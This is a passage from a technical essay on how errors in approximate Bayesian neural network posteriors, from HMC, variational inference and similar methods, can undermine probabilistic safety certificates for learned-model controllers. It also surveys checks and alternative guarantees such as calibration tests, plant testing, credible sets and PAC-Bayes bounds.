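Consider a single step in which the system fails if it lands beyond an edge. Let $m$ be the distance from the predicted mean to the edge, counted as positive on the safe side, and let $s$ be the predictive standard deviation. The probability of landing safely is

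$$P = \Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $m$ is positive, a smaller $s$ raises this probability. If $m$ is negative, a smaller $s$ lowers it, as in the earlier one-step example when the average prediction missed the goal. An overconfident posterior therefore makes a path that the model expects to fail look even worse.

With a single edge, the reversal occurs only when both probabilities are below one half, so it would not affect a controller certified at 0.9. It can affect an average over many cells, such as the puck's, because some cells have paths that are predicted to fail. Suppose that for every cell with margin $m$ there is another with margin $-m$. Since $\Phi(m/s)+\Phi(-m/s)=1$, the average is 0.5 for any $s$. Two posteriors with very different uncertainty could then have the same average reach probability but give different probabilities for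 nearly every cell.

When a small obstacle is surrounded by free space, widening the posterior can lower the computed collision probability even if the predicted path misses the obstacle. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) study this effect, known as probability dilution, for satellite collisions in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. If the estimated miss distance is five times the satellites' combined radius, the computed collision probability peaks at about 1.5%, when the standard deviation of the position error is 3.5 combined radii. It falls to 0.12% at a standard deviation of 20 combined radii, because most of the probability has spread into empty space. At a standard deviation of ten combined radii, the computed chance of a safe pass is at least 99.5% even if the satellites are on a direct collision course.

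Balch and colleagues point out that greater variance would make the satellites safer if their paths really varied at random, but worse tracking data do not make them safer. The certified BNN also treats epistemic uncertainty and process noise alike in its probability calculations, so a very wide posterior could make a small obstacle seem harmless. The requirement to reach a goal partly protects against this, because a very wide distribution also puts little probability on a small goal. A specification that only required avoiding obstacles would lack this protection.

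A controller designed on a learned model can exploit the reversal. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes this for PILCO, whose cost function levels off far from the target. A wide distribution has the lower expected cost when the predicted state is far from the target, because its tail may reach the target, while a narrow distribution has the lower cost when the state is close. This helps PILCO during training because it leads the controller to explore poorly understood states. Similarly, in a state where every action's predicted mean misses the goal, a synthesis algorithm that maximises a reach probability will tend to choose an action whose predicted outcome is uncertain.

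## Is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo a safe reference?

A posterior that is too wide or too narrow can distort a reach probability, so comparing inference methods requires a reference. Most researchers use HMC. Foong and colleagues judged VI and dropout against it, and Farquhar and colleagues treated its samples as the true posterior. Wicker and colleagues describe the HMC certificates for the puck as the more conservative.

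HMC makes sense as a reference because, unlike VI, Laplace and SWAG, it does not fix the posterior's shape in advance, and it is exact in the limit of a long chain. Gillis and Trappenberg describe Markov chain methods as more faithful to the posterior than VI, but computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings.

HMC has also done well on networks like the puck's. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on five standard regression datasets. HMC generally matched or beat SWAG and a form of VI, often by a wide margin in log-likelihood.

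### Has the chain run long enough?

A chain starts at an arbitrary point, so users discard its first samples as burn-in. After that it still has to mix, which means moving through the whole posterior instead of staying in one part of it. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them on some quantity, such as a predicted position. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $b$ the variance of the chains' means. For $M$ long chains, the version of the $\hat R$ diagnostic that Izmailov and colleagues use is approximately

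$$\hat R \approx 1 + \frac{M+1}{M}\,\frac{b}{W}.$$

Values of $\hat R$ near 1 mean that the chains agree. For the thruster of unknown direction, the posterior has peaks at 3 and −3, each with standard deviation 0.5. If two chains settle on different peaks, $\hat R$ for the thruster's strength is 109. If both settle on the same peak, it is close to 1, although they have missed half of the posterior. With random starting points, all the chains settle on the same peak half the time for two chains and one time in eight for four. Whether or not they settle on the same peak, $\hat R$ for the distance moved, ignoring direction, is close to 1.

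For a neural network, $\hat R$ on the weights can wrongly indicate poor convergence, because chains may settle on different arrangements of the same hidden units. In an image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues found values below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but very large values for some weights. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue for wider use of sampling but consider both versions of the diagnostic problematic. Diagnostics on weights are uninformative when many weight vectors give the same predictions, and diagnostics on predictions can make chains look more similar than they are.

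HMC can converge well at the puck's scale. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) ran four chains of NUTS, a version of HMC that chooses its own number of steps, on a network with 50 hidden units and 752 parameters, using house-price data. $\hat R$ was at most 1.01 for both the test error and the learned noise level. In longer runs of their own samplers, the test error settled before the noise level did, so accurate predictions do not show that the uncertainty has converged.

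A sampler that mixes badly can also produce overconfident predictions. On a network with three hidden layers, one of the samplers tested stayed close to its starting point, and its 90% intervals contained only 82% of the test values.

Even a chain that mixes well produces correlated samples. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work with NUTS reports an effective sample size of about 10% of the number of samples. At that rate, 500 sampled networks give an estimate as precise as 50 independent ones. If 80% of them pass a check, the standard error of that share is 0.057, compared with 0.018 for 500 independent networks.

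### The chains behind the puck's certificates

Wicker and colleagues discarded only 25 samples as burn-in on layout v1, 5 on v2 and 15 on the zigzag course. Such short burn-ins are not necessarily a problem, since Izmailov and colleagues discarded only ten for their regression networks. But Izmailov and colleagues recommend much longer simulations between samples, with a trajectory length (the step size times the number of steps) of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's standard deviation. With their regression settings, this comes to about 50,000 leapfrog steps per sample, compared with ten for the puck's chain.

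Fewer steps are enough if each one is longer. The puck's prior has a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the rule gives a trajectory length of 0.42. Wicker and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.05 for HMC. If this is the leapfrog step size, ten steps cover 0.5, which satisfies the rule.

However, a step of 0.05 is stable only where the curvature of the energy $U$ is below $4/0.05^2 = 1{,}600$. Changing one output bias shifts every prediction in that coordinate, so 7,500 transitions with an assumed noise standard deviation $\sigma$ give $U$ a curvature of about $7{,}500/\sigma^2$ in the direction of that bias. The step would be stable only if $\sigma$ were above 2.2, which is implausible for a puck whose controller changes its velocity by at most 0.07 per step.

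The step size may have shrunk during the run, since the settings also include a decay of 0.1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it would have to be below 0.0023 to be stable. Ten steps would then cover at most 0.023, about an eighteenth of the recommended length, and the chain would explore slowly. If the step size did not shrink, HMC may have rejected most proposals and repeated a few networks many times. Alternatively, the code may have averaged the squared errors, whereas a Gaussian log-likelihood sums them. Averaging would make the step stable but give the data far too little weight and widen the posterior.

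To judge the HMC certificate of 0.212, a reader would need the acceptance rate, the results of several chains with different starting points, and $\hat R$ and the effective sample size for predicted next states along the controller's path. The most direct check would be to compute a separate certificate from each chain. If four chains gave average bounds between 0.20 and 0.22, sampling error would be unlikely to explain the gap to SWAG's 0.399, but if the bounds ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, it could explain the whole gap.

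### HMC on 512 processors

For their main experiments, Izmailov and colleagues approximated the posterior as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They ran HMC on 512 Google TPU processors to sample the weights of a 20-layer network that classifies small colour photographs. Every leapfrog step used all 40,960 training images, and every sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour. Three chains produced 720 samples after burn-in. The run needed as much computation as over 60 million ordinary training passes through the data.

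They then measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced HMC's predictions. Two of these were stochastic-gradient samplers, the small-batch variants that skip the accept-or-reject rule. The table gives total variation distances between predicted class probabilities, averaged over test images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. The corrupted images have added noise, blur or other distortions.

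| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Distance from HMC, clean | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 0.245 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 0.214 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 0.194 |

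Ensembles came closer to HMC than VI did, even though many researchers do not regard ensembles as Bayesian. Stochastic-gradient HMC with cyclical steps came closest, at a distance of 0.099 on clean images. Some of that distance may be sampling error, since the HMC chains differed from each other by 0.074.

A method can be close to HMC without having well-calibrated probabilities. On clean images, HMC was underconfident, and the best-calibrated methods were ensembles and VI.

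On corrupted images, HMC was no more accurate than a single network and clearly less accurate than the other methods. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method's good performance on such images may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly. HMC's uncertainty was still useful for recognising unfamiliar images. HMC was less confident about a random street-number image than about a random familiar one with probability 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble.

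### Why the exact posterior can fail on new inputs

A follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced the failure to inputs that never vary in the training data. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights on those pixels therefore have no effect on the likelihood, and under an independent prior their exact posterior is the prior. If noise later brightens a corner, every sampled network multiplies that noise by a random weight. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it sets these weights to zero, and the trained network ignores the noise.

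The follow-up proves a more general result for networks whose first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. If every training input satisfies

$$\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$$

for some constants, then the matching combination of each hidden unit's weights and bias, $\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b$, keeps its prior distribution. The two-thruster data have a dependence of this kind. In every recorded run $u_1 + u_2 = 0$, and the sum of the two weights kept its prior variance of 3.8.

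In a linear model, this uncertainty widens the prediction but leaves its mean the same as the trained model's. In a nonlinear network, it can also shift the mean. For example, a ReLU unit might have input $-1 + wz$, where $z$ was always zero in training and $w$ still has a standard normal prior. Averaged over $w$, the unit's output is 0 at $z=0$, 0.08 at $z=1$ and 0.76 at $z=3$. An ordinarily trained network with $w=0$ outputs 0 for every $z$.

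Experiments support the explanation. When the follow-up study added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the Bayesian network lost accuracy, while the ordinary network lost hardly any. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. Ensembles, SWAG and dropout largely avoid the problem because they stay close to ordinary training. Mean-field VI also does well on shifted images, perhaps partly because it can shrink unobserved combinations of weights, as it did with the thruster sum.

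Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior with little variance in directions that the training inputs do not cover. This prior made HMC competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, but not all. Arnstad and colleagues tried a prior that lets weights be exactly zero. In their samples, the weights on always-black pixels followed the prior, as the explanation predicts, but only 5% of them were nonzero. The resulting digit classifier was more robust to noise than one with an ordinary Gaussian prior, but less robust than one trained in the ordinary way. Arnstad and colleagues did not expect those chains to have converged.

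### How a new controller shifts the inputs

A new controller often reaches states and actions that are missing from the data, and it can also break a linear dependence among the recorded inputs. Suppose the controller that collected the data always braked in proportion to velocity, with $u = -0.5v$. The data then cannot separate the effect of braking from the effect of friction. A new controller that brakes harder will break this relation, so the model's predictions for it will depend on the prior.

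The puck's initial random data rule out such an exact dependence, but synthesis still has to choose actions in regions the data barely cover. Wicker and colleagues note that some synthesised actions point in unexpected directions at states the learning phase had not fully explored, such as the lower triangles of the zigzag course.

HMC's weakness on images can be an advantage here. A corner pixel is irrelevant to which digit someone wrote, so its weight should be zero, but an untried combination of speed and braking usually affects where a vehicle goes. A model that gives that combination zero weight may give a high certificate to a manoeuvre that nobody has recorded. The prior from the follow-up study could cause the same problem by making the thruster sum look almost certain. HMC keeps that uncertainty, although its average prediction may still be wrong.

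### Exact for which prior and noise level?

Even a perfect sampler only gives the exact posterior for the prior and likelihood that someone chose. Users can also temper the posterior by sampling from

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D) \propto \big(p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

Tempering with a temperature $T$ below 1 narrows the posterior into what practitioners call a cold posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, tempering multiplies every variance by $T$.

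The two-thruster model shows how much these choices matter. The table gives the probability of landing within 2 units of the predicted position when both thrusters fire forward, and within 1 unit when they fire in opposite directions. These probabilities exclude process noise in the new run, and every row uses exact inference.

| Model | Both forward | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original (prior variance 1.9, $T=1$) | 0.695 | 0.975 |
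| Prior variance 0.95 | 0.853 | 0.978 |
| Prior variance 7.6 | 0.392 | 0.972 |
| Assumed noise standard deviation doubled | 0.695 | 0.771 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.999 | Nearly 1 |

HMC's result depends on the prior, especially for the manoeuvre that the data do not cover, and on the noise level for the manoeuvre that they do cover. With the temperature lowered to 0.1, HMC gives the forward manoeuvre the same probability as mean-field VI did, so a user can make HMC just as overconfident.

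The prior seems to matter much less when test inputs resemble the training data. Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances gave good accuracy, and on film reviews, accuracy ranged from 86.3% to 86.9% across three families of prior. But most weights in the same networks had posterior standard deviations close to those of the prior, so predictions on unfamiliar inputs could still depend heavily on the prior.

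Earlier work suggested that Bayesian neural networks need cold posteriors to predict well. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images during training. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised a classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. Sommer and Rügamer also cite the choice of likelihood in classifiers as a cause. Neither explanation justifies a cold posterior for a dynamics model trained on unaltered transitions. If the puck's code did average the squared errors, it tempered the likelihood in the opposite direction, with a temperature equal to the number of transitions.

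### Cheaper sampling for small networks

Computation time is no longer a good reason to skip convergence checks on a network the size of the puck's. Wicker and colleagues trained the initial policy and model in about ten minutes, while certification took six hours. Running several longer chains would therefore add relatively little to the total time, especially if certification used only a subset of their samples.

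Newer samplers reduce the computation further. Sommer and colleagues train several networks in the ordinary way and start a chain from each. Each chain takes 50,000 tuning steps and 10,000 sampling steps, which together require 120,000 gradient evaluations. An earlier method that also started from trained networks but used NUTS needed around 1.1 million. With two hidden layers of 16 units, sampling took 19.5 minutes instead of 153 on a protein dataset, and 5.4 instead of 48 on a bicycle rental dataset. Average log predictive density was slightly better than with NUTS on all six datasets.

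The method is faster partly because it omits the accept-or-reject rule, so a small error remains however long it runs. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this error is usually smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, down from 10 or 100 times as long. But they accept that nobody can guarantee convergence in practice, and they note that estimating tail probabilities can take more samples than estimating averages. This matters for certificates near 1, which depend on rare failures.

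Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, first fit the whole network with VI, then run HMC only on the weights that most affect the predictive uncertainty, fixing the others at their VI means. This could underestimate the uncertainty if a fixed weight matters for a new controller. With the two thrusters, fixing one weight and sampling the other would reduce the variance of the sum from 3.8 to 0.19. Thiagarajan and colleagues also say that VI tends to overestimate uncertainty compared with HMC, the opposite of what Wicker and colleagues say, so VI's error could go in either direction.

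Arnstad and colleagues' new samplers allow weights to be exactly zero, which ordinary HMC cannot do. But on the 50-unit network, the version that doesn't allow exact zeros needed about 20 times as many gradient evaluations as NUTS to reach the same effective sample size.

### When is HMC the better basis for a certificate?

HMC is the better choice when separate chains give similar certificates and the engineer can defend the prior and the noise level. The engineer can then vary the prior within a reasonable range to see how much of the certificate comes from the data.

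When the thrusters fire in opposite directions, changing the prior variance hardly affects the result because the data largely determine it, so HMC is a better basis than mean-field VI. When both fire forward, HMC is still preferable because its answer reflects the lack of data, but the exact number depends on the prior. A longer chain would not remove that dependence. The engineer would need independent evidence about the thrusters or recordings of both firing forward.

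A wide posterior is different but not better if its width comes from a poorly mixed chain, an inflated noise level or an arbitrary prior. The published evidence does not rule out any of these for the puck.

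## How can a certificate be protected against a wrong posterior?

Switching to HMC does not remove the risk that a certificate rests on a wrong posterior, because HMC needs its own checks. An engineer can look for errors in the posterior, test the controller on the plant, or certify it under several posteriors. Some guarantees stay valid even if the posterior is poor, but they rely on other assumptions.

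### Checking the posterior

Convergence checks apply only to samplers such as HMC. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a check for any method that can produce samples. It uses artificial datasets for which the right weights are known:

1. Draw a weight vector from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Run the inference method on that dataset and draw $L$ weight vectors from the result.
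3. Choose a quantity that depends on the weights, such as a predicted position, and count how many of the $L$ draws give it a smaller value than the original weight vector does.
4. Repeat with many simulated datasets.

If the method returns the exact posterior, every count from 0 to $L$ is equally likely. If it is overconfident, counts near 0 and $L$ are too common.

For the two thrusters, the true sum of the weights should fall outside the posterior's central 90% interval in 10% of the simulations. Under mean-field VI it would fall outside in 60%, so the check would expose the overconfidence. The true difference would fall outside in only 2%, because mean-field VI overestimates the variance of the difference. Checking the difference alone would make the method look too cautious, so the engineer has to check a quantity that matters to the new controller.

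The check requires one complete run of the inference method per simulated dataset. If a run takes five minutes, 200 datasets take about 17 hours. This is practical for small models in astronomy. *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) used the check on HMC and another sampler for a model with three parameters, and the two samplers agreed in most cases.

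Simulation-based calibration assumes that the prior and the noise model are right, because it generates its data from them. It also averages over datasets, so a method can pass and still fail on the real recordings. A method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass.

Yao and colleagues proposed a quicker diagnostic in 2018, the $\hat k$ that missed a lost correlation in the tests by Huggins and colleagues. It uses the actual data. For each weight vector drawn from the approximate posterior $q$, one computes the ratio

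$$r(w) = \frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The ratios are all equal if $q$ is exact, but if $q$ is too narrow, a few draws far from its centre have very large ratios. The diagnostic fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the largest ratios, and $\hat k$ measures how heavy the tail is. Values above 0.7 are a warning. For the mean-field thruster posterior, the theoretical value is one minus the ratio of the sum's variance under $q$ to its exact variance, or $1 - 0.38/3.8 = 0.9$, so the diagnostic should detect the problem.

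The diagnostic cannot detect a missing peak. In the example with unknown thruster direction, an approximation that covers only the peak at 3 has nearly the same ratio at every draw, so it gets an excellent score. For larger networks, the diagnostic can be too strict. If $q$ makes the standard deviation of each of the puck network's 554 weights 10% too small, about 6.5 million reweighted draws are equivalent to only one draw from the exact posterior, although the predictions may be nearly right. The method also needs a density for $q$, so it cannot be used with MCD or lists of HMC samples.

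Recorded trajectories can reveal errors in the model as well as in the inference. The engineer holds some trajectories back from training, simulates the model from the same starting states, and counts how often the recorded states fall within the model's 90% intervals. This check should cover many steps, because an error that is hard to detect in one step can accumulate. Suppose a plant moves by $w$ plus noise at each step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true $w$ is 0.1 above the posterior mean. If the posterior standard deviation of $w$ is also 0.1, the 90% interval for one step contains the recorded position about 95% of the time. After 25 steps, a model that redraws $w$ at every step predicts a standard deviation of 0.56, but the recorded position is about 2.5 away from the predicted mean, so the 90% interval almost never contains it.

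Checking coverage requires separate trajectories, because successive states in one run are strongly correlated. Even good coverage at the 90% level is weak evidence about failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

### Testing the plant

Running the controller on the plant tests it without using the posterior. If the plant succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, it succeeds in all of them with probability $p^n$. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, 59 runs without a failure show at 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 0.95. At the same confidence, a bound of 0.99 requires 299 runs without a failure, and 0.999 requires 2,995.

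A longer test can allow some failures. To confirm 0.95, an engineer needs 93 runs with at most one failure or 124 with at most two, and has to fix the number of runs in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the result passes makes a false pass more likely. In general, the exact lower limit is the success probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For 90 successes in 100 runs, the limit is about 0.84.

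The same calculation can reject a claim. If the plant's success probability were 0.95, ten or more failures in 100 runs would have a probability of about 0.03. Large errors take far fewer runs to detect. In the corridor example, the model gave a ten-step safety probability of 0.973, while the true value with twice the spread was 0.238. At that true value, five successes in a row would have a probability below 0.001.

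Confirming a high success probability is harder. A plant that succeeds with probability 0.97 gets through 59 runs without a failure only 17% of the time, and one that succeeds with probability 0.99 does so only 55% of the time. Each failure may also damage the equipment, so engineers often start in a simulator, although the result then applies only to the simulator.

A failed test does not prove that the posterior was wrong, because even an exact posterior averages over many possible plants and the engineer has only one. The test is still useful because it estimates that plant's success rate, which is what matters in use. But it covers only the tested distribution of starting states and conditions, whereas a certificate covers every starting state in a cell.

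### The lowest of several certificates

An engineer who cannot decide between inference methods can certify the same policy under each one and report the lowest value for each cell. This value is a valid lower bound under the exact posterior if at least one of the certificates is. For the puck, certification could take about six hours longer for each additional posterior.

Taking the lowest probability across several inference methods protects only against errors that the methods do not share. When both thrusters fire forward, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.695 of landing within 2 units of the predicted position. Mean-field VI and Laplace with a diagonal covariance both give 0.999, and MCD with an average recorded difference of 2 gives 1. The lowest of these three is still too high because all three methods lose the correlation between the weights. Adding HMC would bring the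 minimum down to 0.695. But if all four methods used the same wrong noise level or were missing the same data, even HMC's result could be too high.

The lowest certificate is also not guaranteed to hold for mixtures of the posteriors. Suppose a system must pass through state A or state B on its way to the goal. Under the first posterior, it goes to A and then succeeds, but it would fail from B. Under the second, it goes to B and then succeeds, but it would fail from A. The probability of reaching the goal is 1 under each posterior. But if the model draws from an equal mixture of the two at each step, the system reaches the goal only half the time.

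The backward recursion can cover mixtures by taking the minimum over a set $\mathcal Q$ of posteriors at every step:

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\,\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\int V_{k+1}(\bar x)\,p_q(\bar x\mid x,\pi_k(x))\,d\bar x.$$

In the example this gives 0 because it allows the worst posterior to change from step to step. The result is safe for every mixture but may be too pessimistic to be useful.

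### Guarantees over a family of distributions

Methods based on imprecise probability replace a single distribution with a set of distributions and seek a bound that holds for all of them. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to whole closed-loop runs. Its set contains distributions over starting states and performance scores, not posteriors over the weights of a dynamics model.

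One method runs a simulator from various starting states, scores each run, and trains several networks to predict the score. The highest and lowest predictions form an upper and a lower envelope. The training loss penalises scores outside the envelopes and adds $\beta$ times the distance between them to keep them close together. At the minimum of this loss, scores exceed the upper envelope by $\beta/2$ on average, counting the excess as zero for scores below it, and the same holds for scores below the lower envelope. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a score falls outside an envelope by more than $\lambda\beta$ is at most $1/(2\lambda)$ on each side. With $\lambda = 20$ and $\beta = 0.001$, a score falls no more than 0.02 outside the envelopes with probability at least 95%.

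The bound holds for every distribution in the family, provided that the family contains the true distribution. The proof also assumes that training has minimised the loss exactly. Real training does not guarantee this, so the experiments are needed to test whether the bound holds in practice.

Dutta and colleagues used three small networks on ten simulated robot tasks with up to 47 dimensions. After each round of training, a verification program found the starting state where the networks disagreed most, and the researchers collected 200 more runs near it. They repeated this 20 times. In a test with 20,000 random starting states per task, over 99% of the scores in every task were above the predicted lower limit.

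They also compared their intervals with those from conformal prediction and from a robust version of it that allows for a limited change in the distribution. The target coverage was 95%, and the test starts came from a different distribution than the calibration data. The table shows four of the ten tasks, with the robust version at its most cautious setting.

| Task | Conformal: coverage, width | Robust conformal: coverage, width | Envelopes: coverage, width |
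|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 94%, 3.2 | 98%, 4.8 | 100%, 4.3 |
| Hopper | 97%, 2.9 | 99%, 3.3 | 100%, 2.5 |
| Reacher | 91%, 0.033 | 99%, 0.042 | 100%, 0.085 |
| Swimmer | 92%, 0.0028 | 98%, 0.009 | 100%, 0.05 |

Coverage with the envelopes was at least 99% in all ten tasks, but on Swimmer their intervals were about 18 times as wide as ordinary conformal intervals.

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes lower and upper probabilities for a network's output when the distribution of its inputs, including how they depend on each other, is known only within bounds. It too deals with uncertain inputs, not uncertain weights.

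### Credible sets

A credible set is a set of models with a chosen posterior probability, such as 0.95. If a controller is safe for every model in the set, it is safe with a posterior probability of at least 0.95, however that probability is spread within the set. Each model also stays fixed for the whole run, which suits a plant with unknown but fixed dynamics better than redrawing the model's weights at every step.

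*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) applies this approach to physical systems whose motion follows from their stored energy. The connections between the system's parts are known, but the energy function is learned from data with a Gaussian process. The controller uses a barrier function, which is positive at safe states and falls towards zero near the edge of the safe region, to determine when to intervene. A filter then changes the planned action only as much as needed to keep the barrier function from becoming negative.

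The filter uses one credible set for the stored energy and another for the system's motion without control. If these sets exclude the true energy and motion with posterior probabilities of at most $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, respectively, the system stays safe forever with posterior probability at least $1 - (\eta_1 + \eta_2)$. This assumes that the filter can always find an action that meets its constraints.

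The filter was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, with limits on its position and energy. The planned control signal would have violated both limits. With 25 noisy observations and a budget of 0.05 for each set, the filter kept the mass well inside the limits. With budgets of 0.5, it let the mass move closer to the limits, but the guaranteed probability of safety was then 0.

In repeated trials with 20 observations each, violations became more common as the total budget grew. More training data made them rarer. Predicted and observed violation rates agreed better at large budgets than at small ones, but engineers would want small budgets for a safety-critical system.

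Credible sets make a BNN certificate simpler to interpret, but they do not correct an overconfident posterior, because the guarantee is itself a posterior probability. For an error probability of 0.05 at a single state, Leung and Paré extend the band $\sqrt{2\ln(1/0.05)} = 2.45$ standard deviations on each side. If the exact posterior is twice as wide as the approximate one, the band contains 78% of the exact posterior's mass. If it is ten times as wide, as Foong and colleagues often found between clusters of data, the band contains 19%.

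### Safe sets of weights

A proof can also show that a controller is safe for every weight vector in a given set, regardless of the set's probability. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) does this for BNN controllers acting on systems with known dynamics. The controller draws new weights at every step. Since a Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every weight vector, such a controller will usually have a small chance of choosing an unsafe action.

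The method restricts the weights to a box around the posterior mean. It then looks for a region of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave under any weights in the box. A separate neural network represents this region, and a solver searches for counterexamples. If it finds one, the method adds it to the training data and tries again. If none exists, the system is safe for all time as long as the controller rejects any weight vector outside the box.

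The table shows the largest boxes that they could verify, as a margin on each side of the mean in posterior standard deviations.

| System | Fixed first layer | All layers uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.5 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 1.5 |

These runs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. All three systems have only two or three state variables, and the dynamics are piecewise linear. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly.

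The posterior determines where the box lies and how often the controller rejects a draw, but safety does not depend on it. With 100 independent weights and a margin of two standard deviations, only about 1% of draws land in the box. Redrawing each weight separately until it falls within its own interval avoids most of this wasted sampling.

The same solution does not work for a dynamics model, because an engineer can choose which weights a controller uses but cannot reject a plant's actual dynamics. The conditional guarantee still applies. In the one-step example, the system reaches the goal from anywhere in the cell for any $w$ between 0.8 and 1.2, as long as the noise stays within its cutoff. If a separate measurement showed that $w$ lies in this range, the engineer would not need a posterior. This is rarely possible for networks, since most of their weights do not correspond to anything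 measurable.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") limit how much worse a randomly drawn model or controller can perform on new data than on the data used to choose it. Its weights can be drawn from any distribution, even one that doesn't resemble the exact posterior. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) applies these bounds to controllers for systems with known dynamics and unknown disturbances.

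Let $P$ be a distribution over controllers chosen before seeing the data, and $Q$ one chosen afterwards. The data are $S$ recorded noise sequences, and the cost of a run lies between 0 and $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data and the draw of a controller $\theta$ from $Q$,

$$\text{true cost} \le \text{average cost on the data} + \frac1\lambda\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)} + \frac1\lambda\ln\frac1\delta + \frac{\lambda C^2}{8S},$$

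where $Q(\theta)$ and $P(\theta)$ are densities and $\lambda$ is a positive number fixed in advance. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the true cost is the probability of failure.

The bound can be loose. With 32 noise sequences, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the recommended $\lambda$ is 24.3, and the last two terms add 0.19. The density ratio can add far more. For a controller with 900 parameters, it adds about 12 on average, although the cost never exceeds 1, if $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with independent parameters and the same mean, and $Q$'s standard deviations are half of $P$'s.

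In the main experiment, two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or an obstacle. The controllers had about 900 parameters and were trained on 32 noise sequences. Boroujeni and colleagues compared controllers that only minimise the training cost with controllers drawn from an approximation of the best $Q$ for the bound. They approximated this $Q$ in two ways. One used particles, a few controllers that training moves jointly towards regions of high probability. The other used a normalising flow, which turns a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution through invertible functions. The table shows the results for one of the two network designs.

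| Method | Collisions in testing | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise training cost | 5.27% | 51 minutes |
| One particle | 0.90% | 56 minutes |
| Five particles | 0.69% | 4.6 hours |
| Normalising flow | 0.72% | 1.5 hours |

The 95% margin on the 5.27% was ±6.16 over five random seeds, so this comparison is uncertain. With the other network design, collisions fell from 4.64% to between 0.65% and 0.91%, and the margins were much smaller.

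The computable bound was loose when applied directly, exceeding 1 with up to 128 noise sequences. Boroujeni and colleagues then used part of the data to learn a better $P$ and the rest to compute the bound. This brought the bound below 1 with as few as four sequences. The measured cost stayed below the bound in every test.

But these computable bounds assume that the controller is drawn from the exact best $Q$, whereas the experiments drew it from an approximation. A wrong posterior can therefore still invalidate the certificate, which PAC-Bayes was supposed to prevent. The normalising flow can avoid this problem because its density is known and can be used directly in the general bound above. This does not work for particles, which have no density.

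A PAC-Bayes bound on a dynamics model would limit its average prediction error in the same way, for any approximate posterior. The bound would apply to states distributed like the training data, and a reach-avoid guarantee would also require an argument about how errors accumulate.

### Conformal reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine conformal prediction with a safety check over many steps.

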